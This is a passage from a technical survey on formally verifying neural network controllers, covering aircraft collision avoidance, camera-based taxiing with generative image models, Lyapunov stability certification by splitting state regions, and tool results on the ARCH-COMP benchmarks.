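The assumptions that make the collisions convincing also weaken the safety proofs, because a real intruder can turn and a real sensor can be wrong. The proofs also check for collisions only once per second. At the highest speeds, two aircraft approaching head-on get 2,400 feet closer in that time, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran suggest enlarging the sets to cover the time between checks, but didn't do this in their experiments.

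The safety proofs apply only to the rounded controller, so an aircraft would have to use that version to be covered by them. The original networks may give different advice between the representative points. Bak and Tran expect rounding to make the controller slightly worse but possible to verify. Rounding in effect turns the networks back into a large lookup table, although the aircraft still needs to store only the networks.

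## An aircraft taxiing by camera: splitting when the input is an image

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, few enough to split, but a camera image has far more. TaxiNet, a system from Boeing, steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on the right wing. In the version researchers usually verify, the colour image is 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. Shrinking it to a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels still leaves 128 inputs, far too many to cut into a grid.

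A box of pixel values would also be the wrong set to check, because nearly every image in it would be noise that no camera could record. Nobody can write down exactly which images show a runway from 3 metres left of its centreline.

### A generator in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replace the camera with a generator, a network trained to produce realistic images. Its inputs include the aircraft's state, which is its distance p from the centreline in metres and its heading error θ in degrees. Two more inputs, called latent variables, account for other differences between images, such as how far along the runway the aircraft is. The generator has four hidden layers of 256 neurons and outputs the 128 pixels.

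A second network estimates p and θ from the image, and a fixed rule uses these estimates to set the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ degrees. Joining the two networks gives a single network with four inputs, in which the pixels are a hidden layer. The analysis then follows the aircraft from cell to cell, as in the Horizontal CAS study, but with a range of steering angles instead of a set of advisories.

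1. Cut the range of positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 equal cells.
2. For each cell, bound the steering angle over all states in the cell and all latent values from −0.8 to 0.8.
3. Compute a box of states that the aircraft could reach by the next command, one second later.
4. Follow the cells that these boxes touch, either forwards from the starting cells until the set stops changing or backwards from the runway's edge.

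The grid splits only position and heading. It leaves the latent variables unsplit until step 2, when the bounding tool runs its own branch and bound on all four inputs. Extending the grid to the latent variables at the same resolution would require 268 million cells.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centreline from any position on the runway if its heading error is small enough. They don't report a computing time. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak ran a similar analysis that covered 90% of the state space.

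No method could have covered all of it, because an aircraft 9.9 metres from the centreline and pointing 10° outwards will cross the edge even with perfect estimates. It moves out by another 0.37 metres before it turns back. The 10-metre limit is also lenient. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

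### Two seconds in one network

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) identifies two sources of looseness in this analysis. The analysis pairs every steering angle in a cell's range with every state in the cell, as in the cart example. It also rounds each box up to whole cells, so the next step starts from everything in those cells.

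To avoid the pairing, they use composition, which treats the generator, controller and plant as one function from the current state to the next. They first added the plant's equations to the network as an extra layer and ran α,β-CROWN on the combined network. This failed because the initial bounds on the steering angle went past 90°, where the tangent in the equations becomes infinite. They then switched to nnenum, a tool that analyses ReLU networks exactly and tracks which inputs lead to which outputs. They replaced the plant's equations with a linear approximation and a margin for its error.

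To round less often, they unroll two steps into one larger network and return to the grid only after the second. The view can change between steps, so each step needs its own two latent variables, and the two-step network has six inputs.

| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final set | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 661 | not reported |
| Composition, one step | 40 | 383 | 51 |
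| Composition, two steps | 25 | 240 | 3,955 |

Unrolling the second step removed 37% of the remaining cells but took 77 times as long. On the standard problem the aircraft was already provably safe, so the extra precision only tightened the final set. In a harder version with cells twice as wide in both directions, only the two-step method proved that the aircraft stays on the runway. In another, with a less thoroughly trained controller, both new methods proved this but the original one failed.

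### Why faster control is harder to verify

Cai and colleagues also studied a car that must brake to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle. The state consists of the distance to the vehicle, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 metres per second. They split this range of states into a grid of 100 × 100 cells. A generator produces a 32 × 32 greyscale image from the distance and four latent variables, and the controller issues 20 commands per second.

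Simulations found collisions from 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. The one-step method proved none of the others safe, not even the cell with the greatest distance and the lowest speed. A car in that cell covers at most 1.5 centimetres per step, but this is enough for its box to touch the next cell. The analysis then allows the car to be anywhere in the next cell, including the edge nearest the obstacle, and after enough steps the marked cells reach the obstacle. Rounding only after every second step proved 384 cells safe. Rounding only after every third step proved 2,669 safe and left 3,868 undecided.

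Having the controller send commands less often helped the proof, because the car then moves further between roundings. The three-step method left 7.4% of the cells undecided at 10 commands per second and 3.5% at five. The controller performed slightly worse, with 4.4% more unsafe cells in simulation at the lowest rate.

Verification also became harder for the taxiing aircraft as the command rate rose. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues could verify 90% of the state space at one command per second, 76% at ten and none at a hundred. They then replaced the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin, so that they could analyse continuously changing steering. This raised the figure to 84%, but they had estimated the error margins from samples. When they tried to confirm the margins with α,β-CROWN and nnenum, the results were inconclusive for about 80% of the cells, so the 84%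 is not yet proven.

### Deciding every cell

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) settled all 10,000 cells of the braking problem at the full 20 commands per second. They proved 6,536 safe and found a collision from some state in each of the other 3,464.

Their method follows each cell's box through the run instead of rounding it back to the grid. If the result is undecided, it cuts the cell into a finer grid, usually of up to 6 × 6 pieces. If the cell is still undecided, it follows the box forwards for part of the run and then works backwards from the obstacle to show that no state in the box can reach it. Forward analysis proved 2,208 cells, tighter bounds and further splitting added 551, and the backward step added 3,774. Unrolling settled three, and Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why it helped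 so little.

The whole analysis took 1,043 hours on graphics processors, almost all of it on the cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that their bounds are sound against rounding errors.

### Cutting a dimension that the camera cannot see

The choice of dimension to cut also changes when a controller works from images. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several rules for making this choice on CartPole, a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright. The state has four dimensions, but the image shows only the cart's position and the pole's angle. Each rule had 800 seconds.

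| Which dimension to cut | Share of the starting set left undecided |
|---|---|
| All four | 21.9% |
| The widest | 17.9% |
| The widest, in the worst cell first (greedy partitioner) | 33.3% |
| The one with the largest slope times width (ReluVal's rule) | 86.1% |
| The one that most changes later commands | 8.2% |

ReluVal's rule never cut the cart's velocity, because a single image doesn't show velocity, so the slope of the current command with respect to it is zero. But velocity changes the cart's later positions, and therefore the later images and commands. To account for this, Geng and colleagues' own rule uses simulated runs. For each dimension, it halves the cell along that dimension, simulates a run from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the two runs' commands. It then cuts the dimension with the largest total, which was the cart's velocity in 34% of cuts.

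Some cells contain both safe and unsafe starting states, so no bound can prove the whole cell safe or unsafe. Geng and colleagues cut these cells across the boundary between safe and unsafe states, which they predict from 1,000 simulations. As with the simulation-guided partitioners, a wrong prediction only wastes time. On a four-dimensional braking problem, their rule left 55.6% undecided, and every other rule left more. On a two-dimensional problem, their rule was about as good as the best alternative.

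### Which images the proof covers

All these proofs apply to a loop that contains the generator. If the real camera delivers an image that the generator cannot produce, the proof does not cover the command that follows.

The proof does not cover even all the images that the generator can produce. The braking generator takes four latent values from a standard normal distribution, but the analysis covers only values between −0.01 and 0.01. A normal value falls in that range 0.8% of the time, and all four do about four times in a billion. The proof therefore covers little more than one fixed image for each distance. The same limit applies to the 2026 result because Akinwande and colleagues used the same generator and range.

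They also trained a colour generator whose only latent variable is the sun's altitude, from 0° to 90°, so an engineer can tell which lighting the proof covers. The proof does not cover rain. With this generator they proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions from 3,498 others, but had not yet analysed most of the rest. Geng and colleagues removed the latent variables, which narrowed the range of the computed safety margins by a factor of 1.9 to 69, but their proof allows only one image per state.

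### Measuring the gap to real images

The simplest measure compares pixels. On images not used to train it, Akinwande and colleagues' taxiing generator had a root-mean-square error of 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The generator of Katz and colleagues, which is about the same size, had an error of 0.041. For the colour braking images, the error was 0.118, compared with 0.191 for an earlier generator with over 100 times as many parameters.

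A small pixel error can lead to a large control error. In one of Geng and colleagues' tests, a car has to climb a hill, and commands range from −1 to 1. A generator trained only to match images produced command errors averaging 0.25. Adding a penalty for wrong commands during training cut this to 0.018, although the pixel error rose slightly. Geng and colleagues therefore also compare commands and whole trajectories.

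Katz and colleagues measure recall, meaning how much of the real data the generator can reproduce. This is closer to what a proof requires, because the proof doesn't cover real images that the generator can't produce, whereas extra unrealistic images only make the analysis more conservative.

The "real" images in the taxiing and braking studies come from simulators, X-Plane for the aircraft and CARLA for the car, so the measurements don't show how much the generators' images differ from those of a physical camera.

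### What would close it

In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) state a condition under which the guarantee carries over to real images. For every state and environment, some latent value must give a generated image within ε of the real one. The verifier then checks all images within ε of any generated image. These always include the real image, so by induction the computed sets contain every real run.

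Photographs can refute this condition but cannot prove it, just as random sampling cannot prove safety. A larger ε makes the condition easier to satisfy, but it also lets every pixel vary more, which loosens the bounds. For one test, Ma and colleagues did use 400 hand-labelled physical images from a miniature city where a model car follows a lane.

They reduce the work by sampling starting states instead of covering them all. If 1,000 random starting states all pass, at least 94.8% of starting states are safe, with 99% confidence. This figure still assumes the condition on images holds.

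For the taxiing aircraft, it would be enough to bound the error in the estimates rather than in the pixels. Suppose every real image has a generated image of the same state whose position estimate is within 0.5 metres, and whose heading estimate is within 1°, of the real image's. The steering angles then differ by at most 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 1 = 0.81°. Widening every cell's steering range by 0.81° on each side would extend the proof to the real camera. The hard part is showing that the error limits hold in all the conditions the aircraft will meet.

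Other researchers avoid a trained generator. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, use geometric transformations to build a map from states to images that a verifier can bound. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) describes how to bound all the images a camera could take of a reconstructed three-dimensional scene from a range of positions. Both approaches make the source of the images explicit, but the modelled scene still has to match the real one.

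*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained network to extract a few numbers from each image, instead of generating images. It calibrates bounds on the error in those numbers for different states, then designs a controller that respects its safety limits for any error within the bounds. In tests on a ground vehicle with an onboard camera, it was safe more often than the methods it was compared with. The guarantee holds only while the errors stay within the calibrated bounds, and new lighting or an unfamiliar scene could push them outside.

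## Stabilising controllers: splitting a region of states to certify a Lyapunov function

Most of the closed-loop proofs so far follow the system for a fixed number of steps or show that it stays out of a danger zone. But a controller that balances a pendulum or holds a drone in place has to bring the system back to a resting point, and the guarantee should cover all future time from every state in some region around that point.

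The region of attraction is the set of states from which the closed loop converges to the resting point. Engineers can rarely compute it exactly, so they look for a set that certainly lies inside it. They usually do this with a Lyapunov function, an idea from 1892.

### A quantity that falls at every step

A sliding mass that starts at its resting position but is already moving will first travel away from it. Its distance from rest therefore doesn't fall at every step, even under a good controller. A Lyapunov function V combines all the coordinates of the state into one number, much like an energy, that does fall. If x* is the resting point and x′ is the state that follows x, V must satisfy two conditions:

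- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state.
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

With κ = 0.1, V decreases by at least 10% per step, so it halves within seven steps. Since V approaches zero and is zero only at x*, the state approaches x*.

The states with V(x) < ρ form a sublevel set. If the second condition holds throughout this set, no run can leave it, because leaving would require V to rise. The set is therefore forward invariant, like the cart's interval [0, 2] in the first section, so checking one step is enough for all future time.

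Verifiers work on boxes, though, and sublevel sets are usually curved. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore choose a box B around the resting point and certify S, the part of the sublevel set that lies in B. At every x in B, at least one of these must hold:

1. V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is outside S and there is nothing to prove.
2. V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and x′ is also in B.

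Condition 2 requires x′ to stay in B because the sublevel set can extend beyond the box. A mass at the right-hand edge of the box that is still moving right will leave the box even if V falls, and the verification does not cover states outside the box. If both parts of condition 2 hold, x′ is in B and V(x′) is below ρ, so x′ is in S again and S is forward invariant.

Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in B and then kept only the largest sublevel set that fitted inside B. Yang and colleagues show how much of the region this loses, using a two-dimensional plant whose state shrinks by 10% per step. With B = [−1, 1]² and V equal to the squared distance from the origin, their condition certifies the whole square, while the earlier approach certifies only the disc inside it, 79% of the area. In six dimensions, the corresponding ball would fill only 8% of the box.

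### An example with three cells

Suppose the plant is x′ = 1.5x − u, so that without a command the distance from zero grows by half at every step. The controller is

u = ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x−1) − 1,

which equals x but never goes below −1 or above 1. At x = 2 the strongest command only just holds the system in place, since 1.5 × 2 − 1 = 2, and further out the system drifts away. The true region of attraction is therefore −2 < x < 2.

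This example uses V(x) = |x|, B = [−2, 2], ρ = 1.5 and κ = 0.1. The verifier must show that F(x) = V(x′) − 0.9V(x) is never positive inside S. Repeated halving cuts B at 0, then at ±1, then at ±1.5. The table shows the cells to the right of 0, and those on the left mirror them.

| Cell | Next state | F(x) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.5x | −0.4x, at most 0 | V falls |
| [1, 1.5] | 1.5x − 1, between 0.5 and 1.25 | 0.6x − 1, at most −0.1 | V falls |
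| [1.5, 2] | not needed | not needed | V ≥ 1.5, outside S |

Every run that starts between −1.5 and 1.5 therefore converges to zero. The last cut was necessary because neither condition held on all of [1, 2]. V is below 1.5 at the left end, and F is 0.2 at the right end. The earlier approach would have failed on this box because it requires V to fall even at x = 2.

Yang and colleagues search for the largest ρ that passes. Here it is 5/3, the point where 0.6x − 1 reaches zero, but a verifier that only halves cells could never prove it. Some cell always has 5/3 in its interior, with states just below it that are in S and states just above it where V doesn't fall fast enough. Setting ρ = 1.5 avoids this problem because V still falls fast enough between 1.5 and 5/3, so a small cell that crosses the boundary of S can pass. Lowering κ to 0.01 raises the largest ρ to 1.96, close to the true limit,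 but guarantees only very slow convergence.

### From state to verdict in one computation

Li and colleagues check the conditions on a real system by combining the controller, the plant and the Lyapunov function into a single computation and running the verifier α,β-CROWN on it.

1. The controller network turns the state x into a command u.
2. The plant's equations turn x and u into the next state x′.
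3. A second network, or a formula, computes V at both x and x′.
4. The last layer outputs F(x), V(x) − ρ, and the distances from x′ to the sides of the box.

CROWN then bounds these outputs between linear functions of x. This requires linear bounds on the nonlinear terms in the plant's equations as well as on the ReLUs. For a sine, the verifier uses chords and tangents, and for a product of two quantities it uses planes that touch the product along the edges of the cell. If the bounds are inconclusive on a cell, the verifier splits either its longest side or the side with the largest slope times width. ReluVal also used slope times width, but here the slope comes from CROWN's linear bound.

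Joining the parts matters because V(x′) and V(x) depend on the same x. In the example, V(x′) is at most 0.5 and V(x) is at least 0 on the cell [0, 1], so bounding them separately shows only that F ≤ 0.5. Subtracting the linear functions gives −0.4x, which proves the condition.

Li and colleagues rewrite several other properties as conditions on every state in a box, so the same splitting procedure can check them.

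| Property | Condition at every state in the box | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Stability in continuous time | V < c₁, or V > c₂, or V falls at a rate of at least κV | Runs from V ≤ c₂ reach V ≤ c₁ and stay there |
| Safety, with a barrier function h | h < 0, or h falls at a rate of at most αh | Runs never leave the set where h ≥ 0 |
| Contraction | Any nearby state in the invariant set gets closer after one step | Runs converge to one another |

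In continuous time, the verifier must also check that the state never moves out of the box wherever V ≤ c₂ on its surface. Certifying contraction takes the most splitting for a given plant, because the verifier has to cover pairs of states, which doubles the number of dimensions.

### Why splitting stalls at the resting point

At the resting point, x′ = x and V = 0, so F is zero. Any looseness in the upper bound on F therefore makes the bound positive on a cell containing that point, however small the cell is.

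Suppose a verifier bounds V(x′) and V(x) separately on a cell [a, a + w] in the example, with a + w at most 1. The bound on F is then 0.5(a + w) − 0.9a, so the cell passes only if w is at most 0.8a. Cells must therefore shrink in proportion to their distance from zero. Covering [0.01, 1] takes eight cells, covering [0.0001, 1] takes sixteen, and no finite number of cells can reach zero.

CROWN has the same difficulty with a cell [−w, w] that straddles the resting point. Its best upper line for V(x′) = |0.5x| is the constant 0.5w, and no line below |x| can be above zero at x = 0, so the bound on F there is at least 0.5w. A cut at zero removes the problem, because both functions are linear on each side. For this reason, Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule to favour cuts at the resting point. With curved plant equations, the bound can still be somewhat loose after such a cut.

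One way around this is to accept a small error. In their example code, Li and colleagues use κ = 0.1 and accept F < 10⁻⁶. This proves only that V(x′) is below 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶, so V must fall towards 10⁻⁵, where the 10% decrease equals the tolerance. Below that level, V may not keep falling to zero.

The same arithmetic also applies to disturbances such as gusts of wind. If a disturbance can add at most ν to V at each step, V eventually settles to about ν/κ or less, and runs still cannot leave S as long as ρ is at least ν/κ. The verifier then has to split the range of disturbances as well as the states.

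Another option is to leave the states near the resting point out of the check. For continuous time, Li and colleagues skip the states with V < c₁, as in the table. The proof then shows that every run enters this small set and stays in it, but not that the run converges to the resting point. An engineer who needs convergence has to prove it separately for the skipped states.

### Controllers that see only part of the state

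Yang and colleagues train the controller and V together, and build both so that some conditions hold automatically. The controller subtracts its own output at x* and adds the correct resting command, so x* is a resting point. V is either a quadratic function or a weighted distance from x* plus the absolute difference between a network's outputs at x and x*. Both forms are zero at x* and positive elsewhere, so only the decrease of V and the box condition need checking.

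During training, a gradient-based search looks for states that violate these conditions, and the networks learn from them. The verifier runs only after training. Earlier methods with formal guarantees called computationally intensive solvers throughout training.

The main new result concerns output feedback, where the controller receives only some measurements and a second network, called an observer, estimates the full state. The estimate can be wrong, so the verifier has to cover every combination of state and estimation error in a box. This doubles the number of dimensions, from two to four for a pendulum. The proof allows for a wrong initial estimate but assumes no sensor noise.

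Yang and colleagues certified neural controllers and observers with output feedback for a pendulum and a 2D quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They describe these as the first of their kind to be formally verified. The pendulum's motor could supply only a third of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* that verifying the quadrotor took 8.9 hours with output feedback and 1.1 hours when the controller received the full state.

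### Splitting during training

Training on individual counterexamples can remove every violation and still leave a network that is hard to verify. Even if the property is true, the verifier needs a huge number of cells to prove it when CROWN's bounds are loose. Shi and colleagues therefore train the networks on the bounds, which is possible because CROWN's bounds, like those of immrax, are differentiable.

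A single bound over the whole box would be far too loose to learn from, so their method, CT-BaB, splits the box during training.

1. Cut the box into a coarse uniform grid. These cells are the training examples.
2. For each cell, compute an upper bound on how badly any state in it could violate the conditions. Penalise the networks if this bound is positive.
3. Search each cell for an actual violation, and penalise that too.
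4. After each pass through the cells, halve those whose bounds are still positive. Try the cut along each dimension and keep the one that gives the lowest total penalty.
5. Repeat from step 2. When training ends, give the cells to α,β-CROWN as the starting point for the final proof.

Step 4 measures the benefit of each possible cut directly, whereas most earlier partitioners estimated it from slopes or samples. Shi and colleagues report that this adds little to the training time, because most cells soon pass and a graphics processor can handle the rest in parallel. The final proof is still necessary because the networks keep changing, so a cell that has passed may later fail. It also handles the few cells that training leaves undecided.

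With no other terms in the objective, training could satisfy the penalties by making V large almost everywhere, which would be useless because hardly any state would have V < ρ and there would be almost nothing to prove. To prevent this, CT-BaB adds a term that rewards a large certified region.

| 2D quadrotor | Verification time, Yang and colleagues | Verification time, CT-BaB | Growth of certified region |
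|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16 times |
| Output feedback | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times |

The proofs took less time even though they covered much larger regions. If the growth factors refer to volume, a region 16 times as large in six dimensions is only about 1.6 times as wide in each direction. The times also exclude training, and the comparison combines two changes, since CT-BaB produces different networks and also gives the verifier its cells as a starting point. The tutorial by Li and colleagues, which shares two authors with the CT-BaB paper, gives a more modest figure. It says that certified training can make a 2D quadrotor controller five times faster to verify, but it doesn't specify the setting.

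### The quadrotor as a competition benchmark

The α,β-CROWN team turned this problem into a benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, which Kaulen and colleagues describe in their report on the 2025 verification competition. The controller and V come from CT-BaB. A small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations, so tools that cannot handle sines and cosines can take part too. Any proof therefore applies to a learned approximation of the quadrotor. The combined network has six inputs and only 275 parameters.

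Each instance covers a ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, with randomly chosen limits. The ring leaves out the states closest to the resting point, where splitting stops making progress.

Only two of the seven ranked tools, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, listed the benchmark among those they entered. It was in the extended track, for problems that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include. α,β-CROWN's developers report that the cell-trimming step they added in 2025 reduced the number of subproblems and the running time by over 50% each on neural Lyapunov functions.

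More tools entered cersyve, a related benchmark in the main track. It covers nine control tasks with two to six states, and the verifier must check whether a learned safety certificate keeps the system within its constraints. As with a Lyapunov function, the check must cover the whole state space rather than a small neighbourhood of one input.

### Reusing what a larger cell ruled out

A verifier can also save time by reusing the conflicts (impossible combinations of neuron states) that it found in a larger cell. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* measures how much this helps with Lyapunov functions.

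The test problem was a spacecraft docking system with four state variables, controlled by a network trained with reinforcement learning. A training loop repeatedly generated a candidate Lyapunov function, checked it with the verifier Marabou, and retrained it on any counterexamples. Marabou answered 189 of the resulting 680 queries without splitting, leaving 491 where reuse could help. For these, it spent a limited time on each cell, starting at five seconds. If it reached no answer, it halved the cell along its widest dimension and allowed 1.5 times as long for each half.

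| | Average time per query | Queries solved within 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Without reuse | 84.1 s | 489 |
| With reuse | 43.9 s | 491 |

The saved conflicts ruled out a case or fixed a neuron only 1.7 times per query on average, yet the time fell by almost half. This may be because a conflict used early in a search can remove a very large number of later cases. Reuse could also reduce the number of cells, because a cell that Marabou settles within its time limit doesn't need to be split further, but the paper reports times, not cell counts. Not all 491 answers are proofs of stability, since many of the proposed functions were still in training and had counterexamples.

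### Using curvature to make cells larger

Cells can be larger if the bound follows the shape of the function more closely. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, calculate bounds from the function's value and derivatives at the centre of each cell. Suppose the verifier must show that Φ(x) ≥ 0 on a cell with centre m and half-widths v. Their two simplest lower bounds are

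Φ(m) − K‖v‖,

Φ(m) − |∇Φ(m)|·v − ½H‖v‖².

K caps the slope of Φ and H caps its curvature. The first bound assumes the steepest possible slope everywhere, like the Lipschitz method used on the robot arm. The second uses the actual slope at the centre and allows for the worst curvature around it. The third also uses the actual curvature at the centre, and the verifier keeps the tightest of the three.

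For Φ(x) = x² on the cell [0.9, 1.1], the true minimum is 0.81. With K = 4 and H = 2, which are valid on [−2, 2], the first bound gives 0.6 and the second gives 0.79.

The advantage grows as cells shrink, because the first bound's error is proportional to the cell's width and the second's to the width squared. In six dimensions, halving the error takes 64 times as many cells with the first bound and eight times as many with the second.

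The bounds would still be loose if the caps K and H were too large, so Wei and colleagues use networks whose slope cannot exceed a chosen limit, and they derive caps on the curvature from that limit. V's network must also use smooth activation functions such as tanh instead of ReLU. These restrictions make verification faster but limit which functions the networks can represent. Wei and colleagues tested the method on six simulated systems, including a pendulum, a cart with a pole, a 2D quadrotor and a robot arm.

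Their guarantee allows for disturbances, so they leave out a small ball around the resting point and prove that runs end up close to it. The verifier reports success once its upper and lower bounds on the minimum of Φ are within a tolerance δ of each other, even if the lower bound is slightly negative. V still falls as long as its required rate of decrease is larger than δ everywhere outside the ball.

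An engineer can treat errors in the plant's equations as a disturbance too. If the real system's rate of change never differs from the model's by more than a known amount, a proof that allows for a disturbance of that size also covers the real system. Wei and colleagues point out that the guarantee is then only as reliable as the bound on the model's error, which has to come from separate measurements or analysis.

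## Twelve benchmark problems: splitting at later time steps, and what the verdicts assume

Developers often test their methods on examples they chose themselves, which makes the methods hard to compare. ARCH-COMP, a friendly yearly competition among verification tools, offers a common set of problems and has a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round of this category, which reused the 12 benchmarks from 2025. The plants range from a pendulum with two states to a quadrotor with twelve. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

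*Closing the Loop*, a September 2026 paper by the three researchers who settled the braking problem, tests a new verifier, CLIPPER, on nine of these systems. Two of the systems have more than one controller, so there are 12 tasks. The paper leaves out the double pendulum, the cart with a pole, and an aircraft system that advises pilots to climb or descend.

### Cutting in the middle of a run

CLIPPER unrolls the control loop into one large computation. CROWN's lines can bound the network, but plants contain terms such as v cos θ that combine several states. For these terms, CLIPPER places a grid over the states and stores a lower and an upper value at each grid point, chosen so that the function lies between the surfaces that join neighbouring values. To get an upper bound, it picks a slope and shifts a line with that slope until the line is at or above every upper value. It finds a lower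 bound in the same way from the lower values. Because the surfaces are flat between neighbouring grid points, a line that bounds the stored values also bounds the function, whatever its slope.

For example, take x² on [0, 2] with grid points 0, 1 and 2. The upper values are 0, 1 and 4, and each lower value is 0.25 less. With slope 2, the upper and lower lines are 2x and 2x − 1.25, which leaves a gap of 1.25. Cutting at x = 1 allows slope 1 on the left and slope 3 on the right, and the gap shrinks to 0.25 on both halves.

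CLIPPER can split the range of a starting state, the range of a state at a later step, or the range of a neuron's incoming value. A split at a later step works as a proof by cases. For example, every run has a heading at step 15 that is either above or below some chosen value, so a property that holds in both cases holds for all runs. The proof doesn't require working out which starting states lead to which case. This helps when the line dividing those starting states runs diagonally through the starting set, because it would cut through many cells of a grid.

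The contraction-guided partitioner also cuts cells during a run, but it does so when a cell is about to become too wide. CLIPPER instead estimates how much a cut would help to prove the property. It computes the slope of the property's bound with respect to each state and neuron, and cuts where the slope is largest. ReluVal also chose cuts by slope, and the same objection applies to CLIPPER, since a large slope doesn't necessarily mean the bound is loose there. Akinwande and colleagues leave better rules to future work.

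Each piece then needs its own step-by-step boxes for the rest of the run, because these boxes set the ranges over which the later lines must hold. CLIPPER runs the slower unrolled analysis only where the boxes alone do not prove the property.

To measure the benefit of cutting at later time steps, Akinwande and colleagues ran two versions of CLIPPER until each had 96 pieces. One could cut only the starting states, and the other could also cut later ones.

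| Task | Starting cuts only: time (s) | Volume | Later cuts too: time (s) | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 86 | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 108 | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | 2,272 | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,619 | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |

The final sets were 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller by volume. The systems have four and six states, so the sets were only about 8% narrower along each axis. Splitting at later time steps also took 25% and 15% more time, which could have been used for extra starting cells in the other version.

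CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of the 12 tasks. Most of the looseness came from the plants' equations. On the unicycle, only seven of the network's 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass, so fixing neurons on or off could hardly have helped.

### Ten of twelve

The table gives times in seconds, and a dash means the tool produced no usable result. An asterisk marks tasks whose requirement does not hold for the version of the plant tested. For those tasks, the tools only had to compute the reachable sets.

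| Task | States | Requirement | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | keep a safe distance from a braking car | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 |
| TORA, first controller | 4 | keep every state within ±2 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| TORA, second controller* | 4 | reach a goal | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 |
| TORA, third controller* | 4 | reach a goal | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 | reach a position and heading | 79.1 | 13.3 | – |
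| Single pendulum* | 2 | stay within an angle limit after half a second | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Airplane* | 12 | limit sideways drift and tilt | 14.6 | – | 61.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | avoid one box of states | 3.5 | – | 20.0 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | climb to a set altitude | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | obey a speed limit | – | – | – |
| Navigation, standard | 4 | avoid an obstacle and reach a goal | 865.1 | 265.1 | – |
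| Navigation, robust | 4 | avoid an obstacle and reach a goal | 105.5 | 7.4 | – |

TORA is a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating arm. CLIPPER solved ten tasks, CORA solved eight, and immrax, the interval tool used on the simulated vehicle, solved seven. CLIPPER's lead over CORA is smaller if we count only proofs, with six for CLIPPER, five for CORA and three for immrax. Two earlier tools, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, encode the whole loop as a mixed-integer program and could handle only four tasks. CLIPPER was 3.5 to about 1,000 times faster on those.

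Comparisons like this depend on how well the researchers set up the competing tools. Akinwande and colleagues checked every setting against the tools' own competition scripts. They found that they had run CORA with one default setting for all tasks, which made its sets larger than necessary, so they repeated those runs.

No tool solved spacecraft docking, where the speed limit falls as the spacecraft gets closer to its target. The starting set is already very close to that limit. At its most demanding corner, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403. A box that widens by even a few per cent will contain states that break the limit.

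### Shapes that turn and bend

CORA computed the smallest final set on six tasks and CLIPPER on two. Akinwande and colleagues think CLIPPER did so less often because it reports every set as a box, which loses accuracy when the set rotates. On the unicycle and navigation tasks, the set turns as the vehicle changes heading.

This is the wrapping effect again. If a square set turns by 10° at every step, its box widens by 16% each time and is 3.8 times too wide after nine steps. Cutting the square into cells doesn't slow this growth, because each small box widens at the same rate.

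A zonotope avoids the problem. It consists of a centre plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. Rotating the set only rotates these directions, so it adds no error. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of the factors and can therefore represent curved sets. For example, the points (a, a²) with a between −1 and 1 form part of a parabola. Two other competition tools, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, use Taylor models, which describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the remaining error.

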